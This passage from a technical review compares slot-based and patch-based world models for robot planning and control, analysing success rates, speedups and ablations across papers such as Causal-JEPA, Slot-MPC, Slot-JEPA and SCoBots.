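Causal-JEPA's success rate was 2.66 percentage points lower than DINO-WM's, with about 1% as many input numbers. Nam and colleagues call this comparable performance, while *Slot-MPC* says Causal-JEPA does not match DINO-WM. Both descriptions are defensible. If each success rate comes from three sets of 50 trajectories, as the planning times do, the gap is four trajectories out of 150, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a small loss from none.

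The 30.66-point drop after putting slots into DINO-WM's own predictor is much too large to be chance. Slots seriously hurt performance on this task until Nam and colleagues changed how the model learns its dynamics. They didn't make the same changes to DINO-WM, so a patch model with Causal-JEPA's predictor and hidden histories might regain some of the lead over slots.

The slot encoder also trained on extra data from a variant of Push-T where the objects moved randomly, which makes them easier to tell apart. The slot models' predictors trained for 30 epochs and DINO-WM's for 10, but Nam and colleagues found that longer training didn't help DINO-WM and often made it worse.

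Hiding histories had a larger effect on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Accuracy on questions about what would have happened without a certain object rose from 47.7% to 68.8%. With slots from a SAVi encoder, hiding two objects raised accuracy by 19 points, but hiding four lowered it by 7. The method therefore depends on the encoder. This test has no unstructured baseline, because the network that answers the questions needs slots as input.

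On an L40S graphics card, Causal-JEPA took 673 seconds to plan and run 50 Push-T trajectories, while DINO-WM took 5,763. This 8.6-fold speedup is much smaller than the theoretical saving from using 33 times fewer tokens. That's probably because the planner still has to run its rounds and simulated steps one after another, and each call to the model takes some time however small its input.

### Slot-MPC and gradient-based planning

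*Slot-MPC* uses four slots from SAVi and a transformer that learns their dynamics from random robot movements. Its planner must compare predicted slots with goal slots, which may be in a different order. If slot 1 holds the gripper in the prediction and a cube in the goal image, subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The planner therefore uses Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the pairing $\sigma$ with the smallest total distance:

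$$J=\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert\hat s^{\,i}_{t+H}-s_g^{\,\sigma(i)}\rVert^2$$

Causal-JEPA needs the same step. Matching by distance could still pair the wrong objects, especially if two of them look alike.

Slot-MPC then replaces the search over hundreds of candidates with gradient descent on one. Because the world model is differentiable, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change $J$, and adjust the whole sequence:

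$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\nabla_a J$$

It makes three such updates with a step size $\eta$ of 0.001. The starting sequence comes from a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations.

The test covers two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and pulling a lever, and two tasks from the simulator robosuite. In Stack, the robot must put one cube on another, and in Square, it must place a square nut on a peg. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes. Goal-conditioned cloning trains a policy to imitate the same demonstrations given the goal image, without slots or a world model.

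| Task | Slot-MPC | DreamerV3 | Goal-conditioned cloning | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 64% | 64% | 54% | 0% |
| Lever Pull | 52% | 56% | 10% | 0% |
| Stack | 42% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Square | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slot-MPC matches DreamerV3 on Meta-World, where the four-point difference on Lever Pull amounts to only two episodes. It leads on robosuite, although the 95% confidence intervals on Stack overlap widely (29% to 56% for Slot-MPC and 19% to 44% for DreamerV3). The lead is clearer on Square, where Slot-MPC succeeded 11 times and DreamerV3 never did.

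### How much the demonstrations contribute

Slot-MPC's policy learned from 200 expert demonstrations for each Meta-World task and 1,800 for each robosuite task. The ablations in *Slot-MPC* show how much depends on them:

| Version | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Imitation policy without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning without the imitation policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
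| Sampling instead of gradients | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| One unstructured vector instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |

In Slot-MPC, planning adds no successes to the imitation policy on Meta-World and only three and two successful episodes out of 50 on robosuite. The planner takes three small gradient steps, which probably leave the actions close to those the policy proposed. Most of Slot-MPC's success therefore comes from imitation using slots, and the results provide little evidence about planning with them.

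DreamerV3 learned from rewards, without demonstrations or goal images. It used its recommended settings and trained for a million steps of interaction on each Meta-World task and five million on each robosuite task. Because the two agents were trained so differently, their parity on Meta-World can't isolate the effect of slots.

The comparison with DINO-WM is even less informative about patches. DINO-WM searches by sampling and has no imitation policy to start from. When Slot-MPC used sampling, it also failed almost completely, even with its policy's help. DINO-WM ran with default settings, and Slot-MPC reports that more candidates and more rounds didn't help. None of the agents received the robot's own position readings, and leaving these out lowers DINO-WM's success.

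DINO-WM did somewhat better on its usual test, where the goal is only 25 steps away. It reached 56% of goals on Button Press, 10% on Lever Pull, 0% on Stack and 4% on Square, compared with 80%, 86%, 38% and 18% for Slot-MPC. A fair test of the two latents would give DINO-WM a policy trained on the same demonstrations and let it plan using gradients.

The version with one unstructured vector is the best control because it uses the same demonstrations and planner. Slots make almost no difference on Meta-World, but they raise success by 22 points on the robosuite task Stack and 18 on Square, also from robosuite. Both robosuite tasks require the robot to bring two objects together, while each Meta-World task has a single object to move. This fits SOLD's gains on tasks that required relating objects. However, the unstructured version is again a weak baseline, built on a simple convolutional autoencoder.

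Slot-MPC takes 0.42 seconds to plan one step on Meta-World with an RTX A6000 card, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM. Slots account for only part of this 340-fold difference. Slot-MPC takes 4.2 seconds when it plans by sampling instead of by gradients, so using gradients makes it 10 times faster. The sampling version simulates 320 sequences per decision. If DINO-WM ran the usual 300 candidates for 30 rounds, it simulated 9,000, or 28 times as many. That could explain most of the remaining factor of 34.

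### Objects or just fewer tokens

A planner can save computation without representing objects. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) introduced CompACT, which compresses an image into 8 or 16 tokens. A set of learned vectors gathers information from frozen patch features through ordinary attention instead of Slot Attention. Each token is one of a fixed set of codes, and eight tokens hold 128 bits in total.

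The planning task was robot navigation, in which the agent has to find a path to the place shown in a goal image. The error is the distance between the planned path and the true one, averaged separately over two datasets, RECON and SCAND.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Error, RECON | Error, SCAND | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 784 | 1.262 | 1.065 | 178.8 s |
| FlexTok | 64 | 1.484 | 1.578 | 16.7 s |
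| FlexTok | 16 | 1.625 | 1.503 | 14.5 s |
| CompACT | 16 | 1.330 | 1.358 | 5.8 s |
| CompACT | 8 | 1.373 | 1.391 | 4.8 s |

Planning was 37 times faster with eight tokens than with 784, but the error rose by 9% on RECON and 31% on SCAND. Some of the speedup comes from the discrete codes, because the world model can fill them in directly instead of refining an image over many denoising steps. Measuring the distance to the goal between tokens, without decoding them into images, further cut the planning time with 16 tokens to 2.2 seconds.

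CompACT is an imperfect example of compression without objects, because its few general-purpose tokens may become partly object-like without a slot mechanism. Kim and colleagues show that individual tokens tend to attend to coherent regions, such as an animal, a building or a robot's gripper, and attribute this to the pretrained features, which already separate objects to some extent. Navigation also demands less precision than pushing a block to an exact angle. A direct test would put CompACT's tokens into Causal-JEPA's predictor on Push-T.

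Another approach keeps the patches but ignores some of them. Xu and Grefenstette take a trained patch model and measure how sensitive the planning cost is to each patch $z_j$:

$$s_j=\lVert\nabla_{z_j}\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}\rVert$$

The planner then uses only the half of the patches with the highest scores. On Push-T, these patches cover mostly the pusher and the block. The success rate fell from 88.2% to 86.2% in a maze, but rose from 84.7% to 92.0% in a task with a wall, from 62.4% to 65.2% on Push-T and from 58.7% to 65.6% on Meta-World. Choosing half the patches at random gave only 41.3% on Push-T. In models that attach the action to every patch, however, choosing by score was no better than choosing at random.

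Using only the selected half of the patches made planning 2.6 times faster. On the wall task, also halving the number of search rounds raised the speedup to 5.2 times, with success still at 92.0%. Performance fell sharply below about a quarter of the patches, or 64 tokens. This method can't get down to the six tokens that Causal-JEPA uses, because dropping a patch discards its information, whereas a slot or a CompACT token summarizes many patches.

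*DDP-WM* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to Causal-JEPA's speedup without slots. It predicts which patches will change, runs a large transformer on those alone, and updates the rest with one lightweight attention layer. On Push-T it cut the time per decision from 120 to 16 seconds, a factor of 7.5, and raised success from 90% to 98%. The higher success depends on a separate change to the planner, which counts only the regions where the current image differs from the goal. Without that change, success was 90%, the same as DINO-WM's. A patch planner could adopt the change without the sparse prediction.

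The lightweight background update turned out to be essential. DINOv2 computes each patch's features in the context of the whole image, so the background features shift slightly when the block moves. A version that simply copied them had fewer wrong pixels than DINO-WM after five predicted steps (427 against 524), but its success rate was only 62%. Yin and colleagues found that copying makes the planning objective jump erratically as the actions change, which misleads the search. DLPWM, which uses object particles, had also shown accurate images but poor control, so the problem isn't specific to object structure.

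The table sets the speedups side by side. Hardware and baselines differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

| Work | Slots | What it reduces | Speedup | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | yes | 196 tokens to 6 | 8.6 | Push-T success down 2.7 points |
| Kim and colleagues | no | 784 tokens to 8 | 37 | navigation error up 9% and 31% |
| Xu and Grefenstette | no | 256 tokens to 128 | 2.6 | Push-T success up 2.8 points |
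| Yin and colleagues | no | full prediction for changing patches only | 7.5 | Push-T success up 8 points |

Fast planning therefore doesn't require object structure. Slots speed up planning by shortening the description of a scene, but patch models can achieve a similar speedup on Push-T by spending less computation on the background. Yin and colleagues' approach also works in scenes without clear objects for slots to represent. It beat DINO-WM at shaping a rope and, by a small margin, at gathering loose particles.

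### Slot-JEPA

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, use slots to improve the planning signal instead of to reduce the number of tokens. Their encoder splits a video into 16 slots $s_k$, which stay fixed, and masks $m_{t,k,n}$, which give the share of patch $n$ that belongs to slot $k$ at time $t$. Together they approximate the original patch features:

$$Z_{t,n}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{16}m_{t,k,n}\,s_k$$

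The world model predicts only how the masks move. Each slot has a mask over the whole grid, so the model doesn't work with just six tokens, as Causal-JEPA does. The current image and the goal share the same slots, so the planner doesn't have to match slots between them.

Slot-JEPA also uses the masks to measure distance to the goal, by adding a transport cost based on how far the predicted mask would have to move to cover the goal mask. Suppose a block covers one patch and its goal is 10 patches away. If the block moves to within 5 patches, the patch-by-patch difference between the two masks doesn't change, because they still don't overlap. But with squared distances, the transport cost falls from 100 to 25, which gives the planner a signal that the block is getting closer. A mask can also grow or shrink, with a penalty, for instance when something hides part of the object.

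In 50 cases per task, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 92% on Push-T and 100% in both a maze and a two-room navigation task. DINO-WM succeeded in 74% on Push-T, 100% in the maze and 50% in the two-room task. When it also received the goal as numerical coordinates, it scored 88% on Push-T and 84% in the two-room task. Slot-JEPA also led when the layouts or object shapes were new, after it had explored each one with random actions.

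Wen and colleagues then tested a simulated robot arm on 108 cases. Slot-JEPA builds on V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video model that plans with patches. The middle column shows a version that keeps the patches but adds Slot-JEPA's predictor, which looks up relevant past movements in a memory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2.1 | V-JEPA 2.1 with memory predictor | Slot-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
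| Pick | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Rotate | 6 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Place | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| **Total** | 38 of 108 | 63 of 108 | 93 of 108 |

This is one of the largest leads for an object-centric planner over a patch-based one, even though the patch models received the target's true position to guide them on Rotate and Place while the arm was far away. But the memory predictor accounts for 25 of the 55 additional successes, and slots and the transport cost together account for the other 30.

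An ablation suggests that the transport cost is important. Without it, Slot-JEPA's success rate on Push-T fell from 92% to 82%, below DINO-WM's 88% with goal coordinates. On Reach, its successes fell from 18 to 16, the same number as for patches with the memory predictor. Object structure still contributes, since the transport cost needs a mask for each part of the scene. But the masks don't have to match objects exactly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a slot may cover several objects or only part of one, yet the planner succeeds in most cases.

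The encoder took more training than the small ones in Causal-JEPA and Slot-MPC. Training it together with the predictor on about 240,000 internet video clips took 30 hours on eight RTX 4090 cards. But the same frozen encoder served every planar task and the robot arm, whereas Causal-JEPA and Slot-MPC train their slot encoders on images from the environment used for planning.

Scores on Push-T are hard to compare between papers. DINO-WM reaches 91.33% in Nam and colleagues' tests, 90% in Yin and colleagues', and 74% or 88% in Wen and colleagues'. Xu and Grefenstette's full-patch model, built on the same framework, reaches 62.4%. This spread across setups is far larger than the 2.66 points between Causal-JEPA and its DINO-WM baseline.

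## Slot quality and robustness to changed scenes

Causal-JEPA came within three percentage points of DINO-WM on Push-T, even though its slots often split an object or mixed it with the background. It is therefore unclear whether separating the objects contributed to the result. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the slots while keeping the dynamics model and planner fixed. They also changed the colours, sizes and shapes in the scene to see how slots affect planning under distribution shift.

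Their model, SlotContrast-WM, is Causal-JEPA without hidden histories and without the token for the robot's position and motion. It replaces the VideoSAUR encoder with SlotContrast, which learns to reconstruct patch features and keep each slot consistent between consecutive frames. Each slot then tends to hold the same object in the prediction and the goal image, so the planner can compare the two slot by slot without Hungarian matching.

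### Two measures of slot quality

The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) covers only pixels that belong to objects. It measures how often the model groups pairs of these pixels correctly, with two pixels in the same slot if they belong to the same object and in different slots if they don't. Like the adjusted Rand index used to test Slot Attention, the score is corrected for chance.

Mean best overlap (mBO) measures how closely the masks fit. For each true object $G_i$, it finds the predicted mask $M_k$ with the largest overlap, then averages over the $N$ objects:

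$$\text{mBO}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k\frac{|G_i\cap M_k|}{|G_i\cup M_k|}$$

Suppose a block covers 400 pixels and its slot covers those pixels plus 400 background pixels. Their overlap is 400/800, or 0.5. FG-ARI can still be perfect because it excludes background pixels.

Nazirjonov and colleagues use the video versions of both measures, which treat all frames of a clip together. If two slots swap equally large objects halfway through a clip, every frame can have perfect masks, but the best overlap for each object falls to one third. This matters for planning because a world model needs to follow the same object over time.

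Both measures depend only on the masks. A slot can have a perfect mask and still contain a poor description of its object.

### Planning success and cleaner masks

Nazirjonov and colleagues saved the SlotContrast encoder at several stages of training and trained a separate world model on each version. On Push-T, planning success correlated strongly with FG-ARI (0.96) and mBO (0.94), but it levelled off once the slots separated the objects well.

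These correlations don't establish that cleaner masks cause better planning. All the points are checkpoints of one encoder, so those with better masks had usually trained longer. Longer training could also have improved the contents of the slots, for example by making them encode the block's angle more precisely. A stronger test would compare encoders with the same amount of training but different mask quality.

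The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Yoon and colleagues' model-free experiments, where better segmentation was not associated with better control. Their pretrained slot encoders all separated objects well, so the differences between them may have been too small to affect control.

On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, planning success levelled off much earlier. Nazirjonov and colleagues point out that the large, easily separated arm dominates the quality scores. FG-ARI counts pairs of pixels, and an object with ten times as many pixels contains about a hundred times as many pairs. An encoder can therefore score well while representing the small cube badly. The task also leaves less room for improvement, because random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% on Push-T.

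Another experiment suggests that planning can tolerate overlapping masks. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) introduced a model that learns slots and their dynamics together, without pretrained features or reconstruction. One of its losses encourages each slot to cover similar content in every frame. Removing this loss made the masks overlap more, but success on Push-T fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. Each version had one training run, and with success so close to 100%, a small effect would be easy to miss.

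GOLeWM's other training losses mattered far more. The model combines the slots into a summary of the whole scene and predicts how that summary will change. Without this prediction, success fell to 56.0%. In a separate comparison over three runs, a version that learned by reconstructing images instead scored 81.0% on Push-T and 63.9% on OGBench-Cube, against 96.1% and 92.0% for GOLeWM. The lower performance of earlier slot agents may therefore be partly due to how their encoders learned rather than to their use of slots.

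### What Causal-JEPA's additions compensated for

Nazirjonov and colleagues then restored the two aids they had removed from Causal-JEPA, which were hidden slot histories and the token for the robot's position and motion ("body position" in the table). They tested every combination of these aids with good slots from SlotContrast and with weak slots from VideoSAUR. The table gives success rates on Push-T.

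| Encoder | Body position | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Good slots alone reached 84.7%, one success in 150 attempts (50 goals, three seeds) short of the 85.3% that the full Causal-JEPA recipe reached with weak slots. Weak slots alone reached 74.7%. The 10-point gap between the encoders is about twice its standard error, and part of it may come from newer pretrained features, since SlotContrast used DINOv3 here, while Nam and colleagues had built their VideoSAUR encoder on DINOv2.

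With weak slots, adding body position alone left success almost unchanged, and hiding one slot's history alone lowered it to 52.0%. Doing both raised it to 85.3%. Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that hiding histories leads the model to rely on body position as a shortcut.

This explanation makes sense on Push-T. VideoSAUR's slots mix the pusher with its surroundings, so they may locate it imprecisely, while the body-position token gives its exact location. The token adds little when recent slots already predict the next ones fairly well. Hiding a slot's history during training makes the token more useful.

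Hiding histories was meant to make the model learn how objects affect one another. If this were the main source of the gain, hiding histories should also have helped without body position, but it lowered success with both encoders. Nam and colleagues found the original gain using only models that received body position, so their comparison could not show that the gain depended on it.

Nam and colleagues saw a large loss when they put slots into DINO-WM's predictor, but their slots were weak. The retest also suggests that a better encoder might have avoided some of that loss without any change to the predictor.

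### LeWM as a single-vector baseline

Nazirjonov and colleagues tested robustness by comparing SlotContrast-WM with DINO-WM and LeWM. LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), compresses each frame into one unstructured vector. Its encoder and predictor are trained together from pixels, without rewards, reconstruction or pretrained features.

Learning only to predict the next vector has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which every image gets the same vector and every prediction is correct. LeWM prevents this with a second loss term:

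$$\mathcal L=\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted vector and $z_{t+1}$ is the encoded one. SIGReg projects the batch of vectors $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes projections that don't follow a normal distribution. If every image had the same vector, all the projected values in each direction would be identical and the penalty would be high.

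LeWM is another model that plans quickly without slots, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ordinary tests, LeWM succeeded in 94% of Push-T episodes and DINO-WM in 92%. On OGBench-Cube, LeWM scored 72% and DINO-WM 86%.

### Changed colours, sizes and shapes

Nazirjonov and colleagues trained each model on one version of a scene and then changed one feature at a time. On Push-T, they recoloured the pusher, block, goal marker or background, changed the size of the objects, or gave them new shapes. On OGBench-Cube, they changed the colour and size of the cube, the colour of the arm and floor, the lighting, and the camera angle by 5 degrees. The main results were:

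| Change | SlotContrast-WM | DINO-WM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, appearance of objects | highest success | moderate loss | collapses |
| Push-T, background colour | has difficulty | has difficulty | largest loss |
| Push-T, shape of objects | fails | fails | fails |
| OGBench-Cube, cube or arm | close to normal | close to normal | fairly robust |
| OGBench-Cube, floor, camera or lighting | close to normal | close to normal | loses success, in some cases falling near chance |

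SlotContrast-WM was the most robust overall, but DINO-WM had much of the same robustness without slots. Both use frozen features from vision networks trained on large image collections. LeWM learned only from scenes in which, for example, a grey block always lay on a white background, so it had no data from which to learn that a red block moves in the same way.

The comparison with LeWM can't isolate the benefit of slots, because SlotContrast-WM has both slots and pretrained features. DINO-WM has only the pretrained features, so the smaller gap between it and SlotContrast-WM is a better estimate of what slots add. But some of that gap may come from the encoders, since DINO-WM used DINOv2 and SlotContrast-WM used the newer DINOv3. On this evidence, pretrained features account for at least as much of the robustness as object structure does.

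GOLeWM could help separate the two causes, because it has slots but no pretrained features. Slots seem to help under normal conditions. Planning with them succeeded in 96.1% of Push-T episodes and 92.0% of OGBench-Cube episodes, compared with 88.1% and 71.3% when the same trained model planned with its summary vector. But Donninelli and Panizon did not test changed scenes. If GOLeWM failed under new colours as LeWM does, that would be strong evidence that the robustness comes from pretraining.

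New shapes pose a different problem because they change how objects move on contact. The same push may turn a T-shaped block and an L-shaped block differently. Even if a slot isolates the new block perfectly, the dynamics model can still predict its motion wrongly. Slot-JEPA did better than its baselines with new shapes, but only after exploring each one.

### Numbers from a separate test

*stable-worldmodel* includes a separate Push-T test of LeWM and DINO-WM, without a slot model. The table gives success rates after one change at a time.

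| Change | LeWM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Pusher colour | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Block colour | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| Background colour | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Pusher size | 22.0% | 4.0% |
| Block size | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Pusher shape | 26.0% | 18.0% |
| Block shape | 12.0% | 8.0% |

LeWM again lost much of its success under every change, while DINO-WM's success rate barely changed when the pusher or block had a new colour. However, DINO-WM succeeded only 20.0% of the time in the unchanged scene, so its rate had little room to fall. It still dropped to 4.0% when the pusher changed size, so pretrained features did not protect the model against every change. Even in the unchanged scene, both models scored far below their results in the ordinary test, which suggests that this test used harder starting positions or goals.

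The same researchers also checked whether prediction error explained the failures. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, from familiar expert data to randomly generated scenes with every feature changed. Larger changes produced larger errors, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. This gap between prediction and control appeared in both LeWM and PLDM, which have unstructured latents, and is similar to the one found earlier in DLPWM, an object-centric model.

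### What slots lose from patch features

Research outside control tasks suggests why slots may add so little to patch features. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected patches or slots to language models and tested them on questions about photographs. Patches did better on almost every test, with an especially large gap when the model had to locate an object from a description. On one such test, using DINOv2 features and the language model Vicuna-7B, patches scored 67.4 and the best slot encoder, FT-DINO, scored 45.1.

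Seven slots may be too few for a photograph, so Dey and colleagues also ran FT-DINO with 64 and 144 slots. They then kept each slot's mask but replaced its contents with the average of the original patch features under that mask. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, and CV-Bench includes questions about spatial relations. The last column shows how often a simple classifier identified an object's category from its vector.

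| Input | POPE | CV-Bench | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 86.8 | 59.2 | – |
| 7 slots | 82.3 | 55.5 | 49.1% |
| 7 patch averages | 83.0 | 58.5 | 61.2% |
| 64 slots | 83.7 | 57.3 | 66.4% |
| 64 patch averages | 84.3 | 58.2 | 74.6% |
| 144 slots | 83.2 | 56.9 | 68.9% |
| 144 patch averages | 84.1 | 58.7 | 77.7% |

Even 144 slots did not close the gap to patches, so a shortage of slots can't fully explain it. Averaging the patch features under the same masks worked better than using slots, even though the number of vectors was the same. The slot encoder must therefore lose useful information when it turns the features under a mask into a slot.

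The size of that loss depends on the encoder. With seven slots from DINOSAUR, the classifier identified 62.8% of categories whether it used the slots or the patch averages. DINOSAUR has worse masks than FT-DINO, but its slots scored slightly higher on CV-Bench, 56.5 to 55.5, so choosing an encoder by its masks alone could lead to worse performance.

Patch averages also let researchers test the masks separately from the contents of the slots. When Dey and colleagues filled the masks from FT-DINO and DINOSAUR with the same DINOv2 features, FT-DINO's better masks scored 58.5 on CV-Bench and DINOSAUR's scored 56.2. This is stronger evidence that mask quality matters than a correlation across checkpoints of one encoder, but CV-Bench tests question answering, not planning. A planner could use patch averages instead of slots and still have few vectors, but Dey and colleagues did not test this.

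### Unseen combinations of familiar properties

Slots do better in another test outside control, which uses simpler images and a smaller network to read them. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) generated scenes with three to six objects and held out some combinations of object properties. They then tested a question-answering network on objects with those combinations.

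On CLEVRTex, a set of textured scenes, Kapl and colleagues held out 20% of the combinations and trained on 80%, 40% or 20%. They used DINOv2's 256 patches or seven slots built from them. The table shows accuracy on the held-out combinations for question-answering networks with two and five layers.

| Combinations in training | Patches, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Patches, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
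|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

With the smaller network, slots outperformed patches at every level of training variety. The larger network did better with patches when trained on many combinations, but slots and patches were equal at the hardest level. CLEVRTex was the most favourable dataset for slots. On the other two, slots beat patches by at most 1.6 points with the smaller network and trailed them by up to 3.5 with the larger one.

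Having fewer vectors doesn't explain the slot encoder's advantage on CLEVRTex. When Kapl and colleagues used ordinary attention to compress the patches into seven vectors, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 4.8 points with the smaller network. However, the slot encoder had an extra stage of training on images from the same dataset, which may account for some of its lead.

Good object descriptions don't guarantee that a network will handle new combinations. A network given the true properties of every object reached almost 100% after training on 80% of the combinations, but struggled to reach 80% after training on only 20%. Yoon and colleagues had seen a similar problem in control, where an agent given the true object properties failed to transfer a comparison rule to new colours.

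The size of the reading network may help explain why *Lost in the Slots* reached a less favourable conclusion about slots. Its language models had up to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones benefited more from patches. A large network can probably work out which patches belong together without slots. Policies in reinforcement learning are usually much smaller and learn from limited data, which is closer to the conditions where Kapl and colleagues saw a gain from slots. However, cluttered real scenes are closer to the photographs on which slots worked poorly.

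Patches also needed more computation than slots to reach the same accuracy. On the easiest version of Super-CLEVR, another of the datasets, they needed 1.5 times as much. With three times as much, their accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

### More objects than in training

A slot model can process an extra object with the same parameters, but its policy may still fail in a crowded scene. When a policy attends to all objects at once, each new object can draw attention weight away from the relevant one. If the relevant cube has an attention score of 2 and every other cube has a score of 0, the relevant cube gets 71% of the weight among four cubes but only 20% among thirty.

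*Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues, 2026) introduced WAVE, a method that keeps the policy's input the same size. In the robot control experiments, the robot receives the true state of every object instead of images or slots, so they test the policy without errors from a slot encoder.

WAVE starts with a frozen skill that can move one cube. A selection policy chooses the next cube, and the skill receives a description of the scene as if that cube were the only one. A second policy then adjusts each number $z$ that goes into or comes out of the skill:

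$$\tilde z=mz+o$$

This second policy accounts for the other cubes when it chooses the multiplier $m$ and offset $o$, for example to steer the arm around a stack. It scores each neighbouring cube and keeps only the lowest values, so a close obstacle has the same effect whether the scene has three cubes or thirty.

After training with one to seven cubes, WAVE succeeded in at least 92% of episodes when stacking up to twenty cubes in towers of three, and in 48% with thirty. Success with thirty cubes ranged across tasks from 90% for arranging them in a line to 8% for building a pyramid. In many failed episodes, the robot ran out of time because it kept knocking over cubes it had already placed. Tripling the time limit raised success at stacking thirty cubes from 48% to 67%.

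Mattes and colleagues also trained a transformer that attends to a separate vector for each object. With the same training budget, it stacked one cube in 53% of episodes and never succeeded with two or more. Because it failed on the numbers of cubes it trained with, this result doesn't show how well such a policy would generalize after learning the task. In earlier work, the same kind of transformer learned from pixels with three objects and generalized to six.

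Another baseline is more informative because it did learn the training tasks. It kept most of WAVE's design but chose its adjustments to the skill's input once per episode instead of at every step. It stacked six cubes in 90% of episodes, but its success rate fell to 60% with ten cubes and 8% with twenty, while WAVE's was 98% with ten and 95% with twenty. Both had perfect information about each object, so the difference came from how the policy used that information.

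FIOC-WM also performed better than DreamerV3 when the number of objects rose from three to eight, but its test involved pushing and toggling, which require less precise placement than stacking. WAVE did much worse with a Franka Panda arm and gripper, stacking six cubes in 75% of episodes and ten in 37%. Mattes and colleagues think the arm's large body probably knocked neighbouring cubes out of place.

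## Score and readability in object-based Atari agents

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave their agents accurate object data instead of images, as Mattes and colleagues did, but their aim was to let a person read and correct the agents' decisions. These Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) make it possible to weigh readability against score. SCoBots are model-free, so the results are evidence about using objects as inputs to a policy, not about learning how objects move.

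### From objects to rules

SCoBots divide the policy into three steps:

$$s_t\xrightarrow{\;\omega\;}\Omega_t\xrightarrow{\;\mu\;}\Gamma_t\xrightarrow{\;\rho\;}a_t$$

The extractor $\omega$ turns recent frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$, each with a class, position, previous position, size, colour and orientation. A fixed set of functions $\mu$ then computes named relations $\Gamma_t$, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. The action selector $\rho$ uses these relations to choose the action $a_t$. Every number in $\Omega_t$ and $\Gamma_t$ has a meaning that a person can look up, unlike the numbers in a slot.

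The last step starts as a small neural network trained with PPO. The VIPER algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, which chooses each action through a series of yes-or-no tests. In one state of Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is above 15 pixels. The tree itself plays the game, so its tests show how each action was chosen without any need to guess what a network is doing.

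A person can guide the agent by removing objects, properties, relations or actions that seem irrelevant. The person can also add a reward built from the relations,

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t)=\sum_{g\in\Gamma_t}\alpha_g\,g$$

where the weight $\alpha_g$ sets how strongly the agent gains or loses reward from relation $g$. In Pong, a negative weight on the vertical distance between paddle and ball would encourage the agent to stay level with the ball.

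### Scores against pixel-based agents

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and a pixel-based PPO agent on nine games, with 20 million frames and three seeds per game. The table gives average game scores.

| Game | PPO from pixels | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
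| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Unguided SCoBots match or beat the pixel agent in every game except Freeway, where they trail by less than a point. Guidance has mixed effects, and on Boxing it lowers the score by 28 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that SCoBots are at least on par in every game. The researchers had removed the boxers' previous positions, so the guided agent may have been unable to detect how its opponent was moving. Converting the network into a tree may also have lowered the score, since the labels don't make clear whether the unguided scores come from trees or networks.

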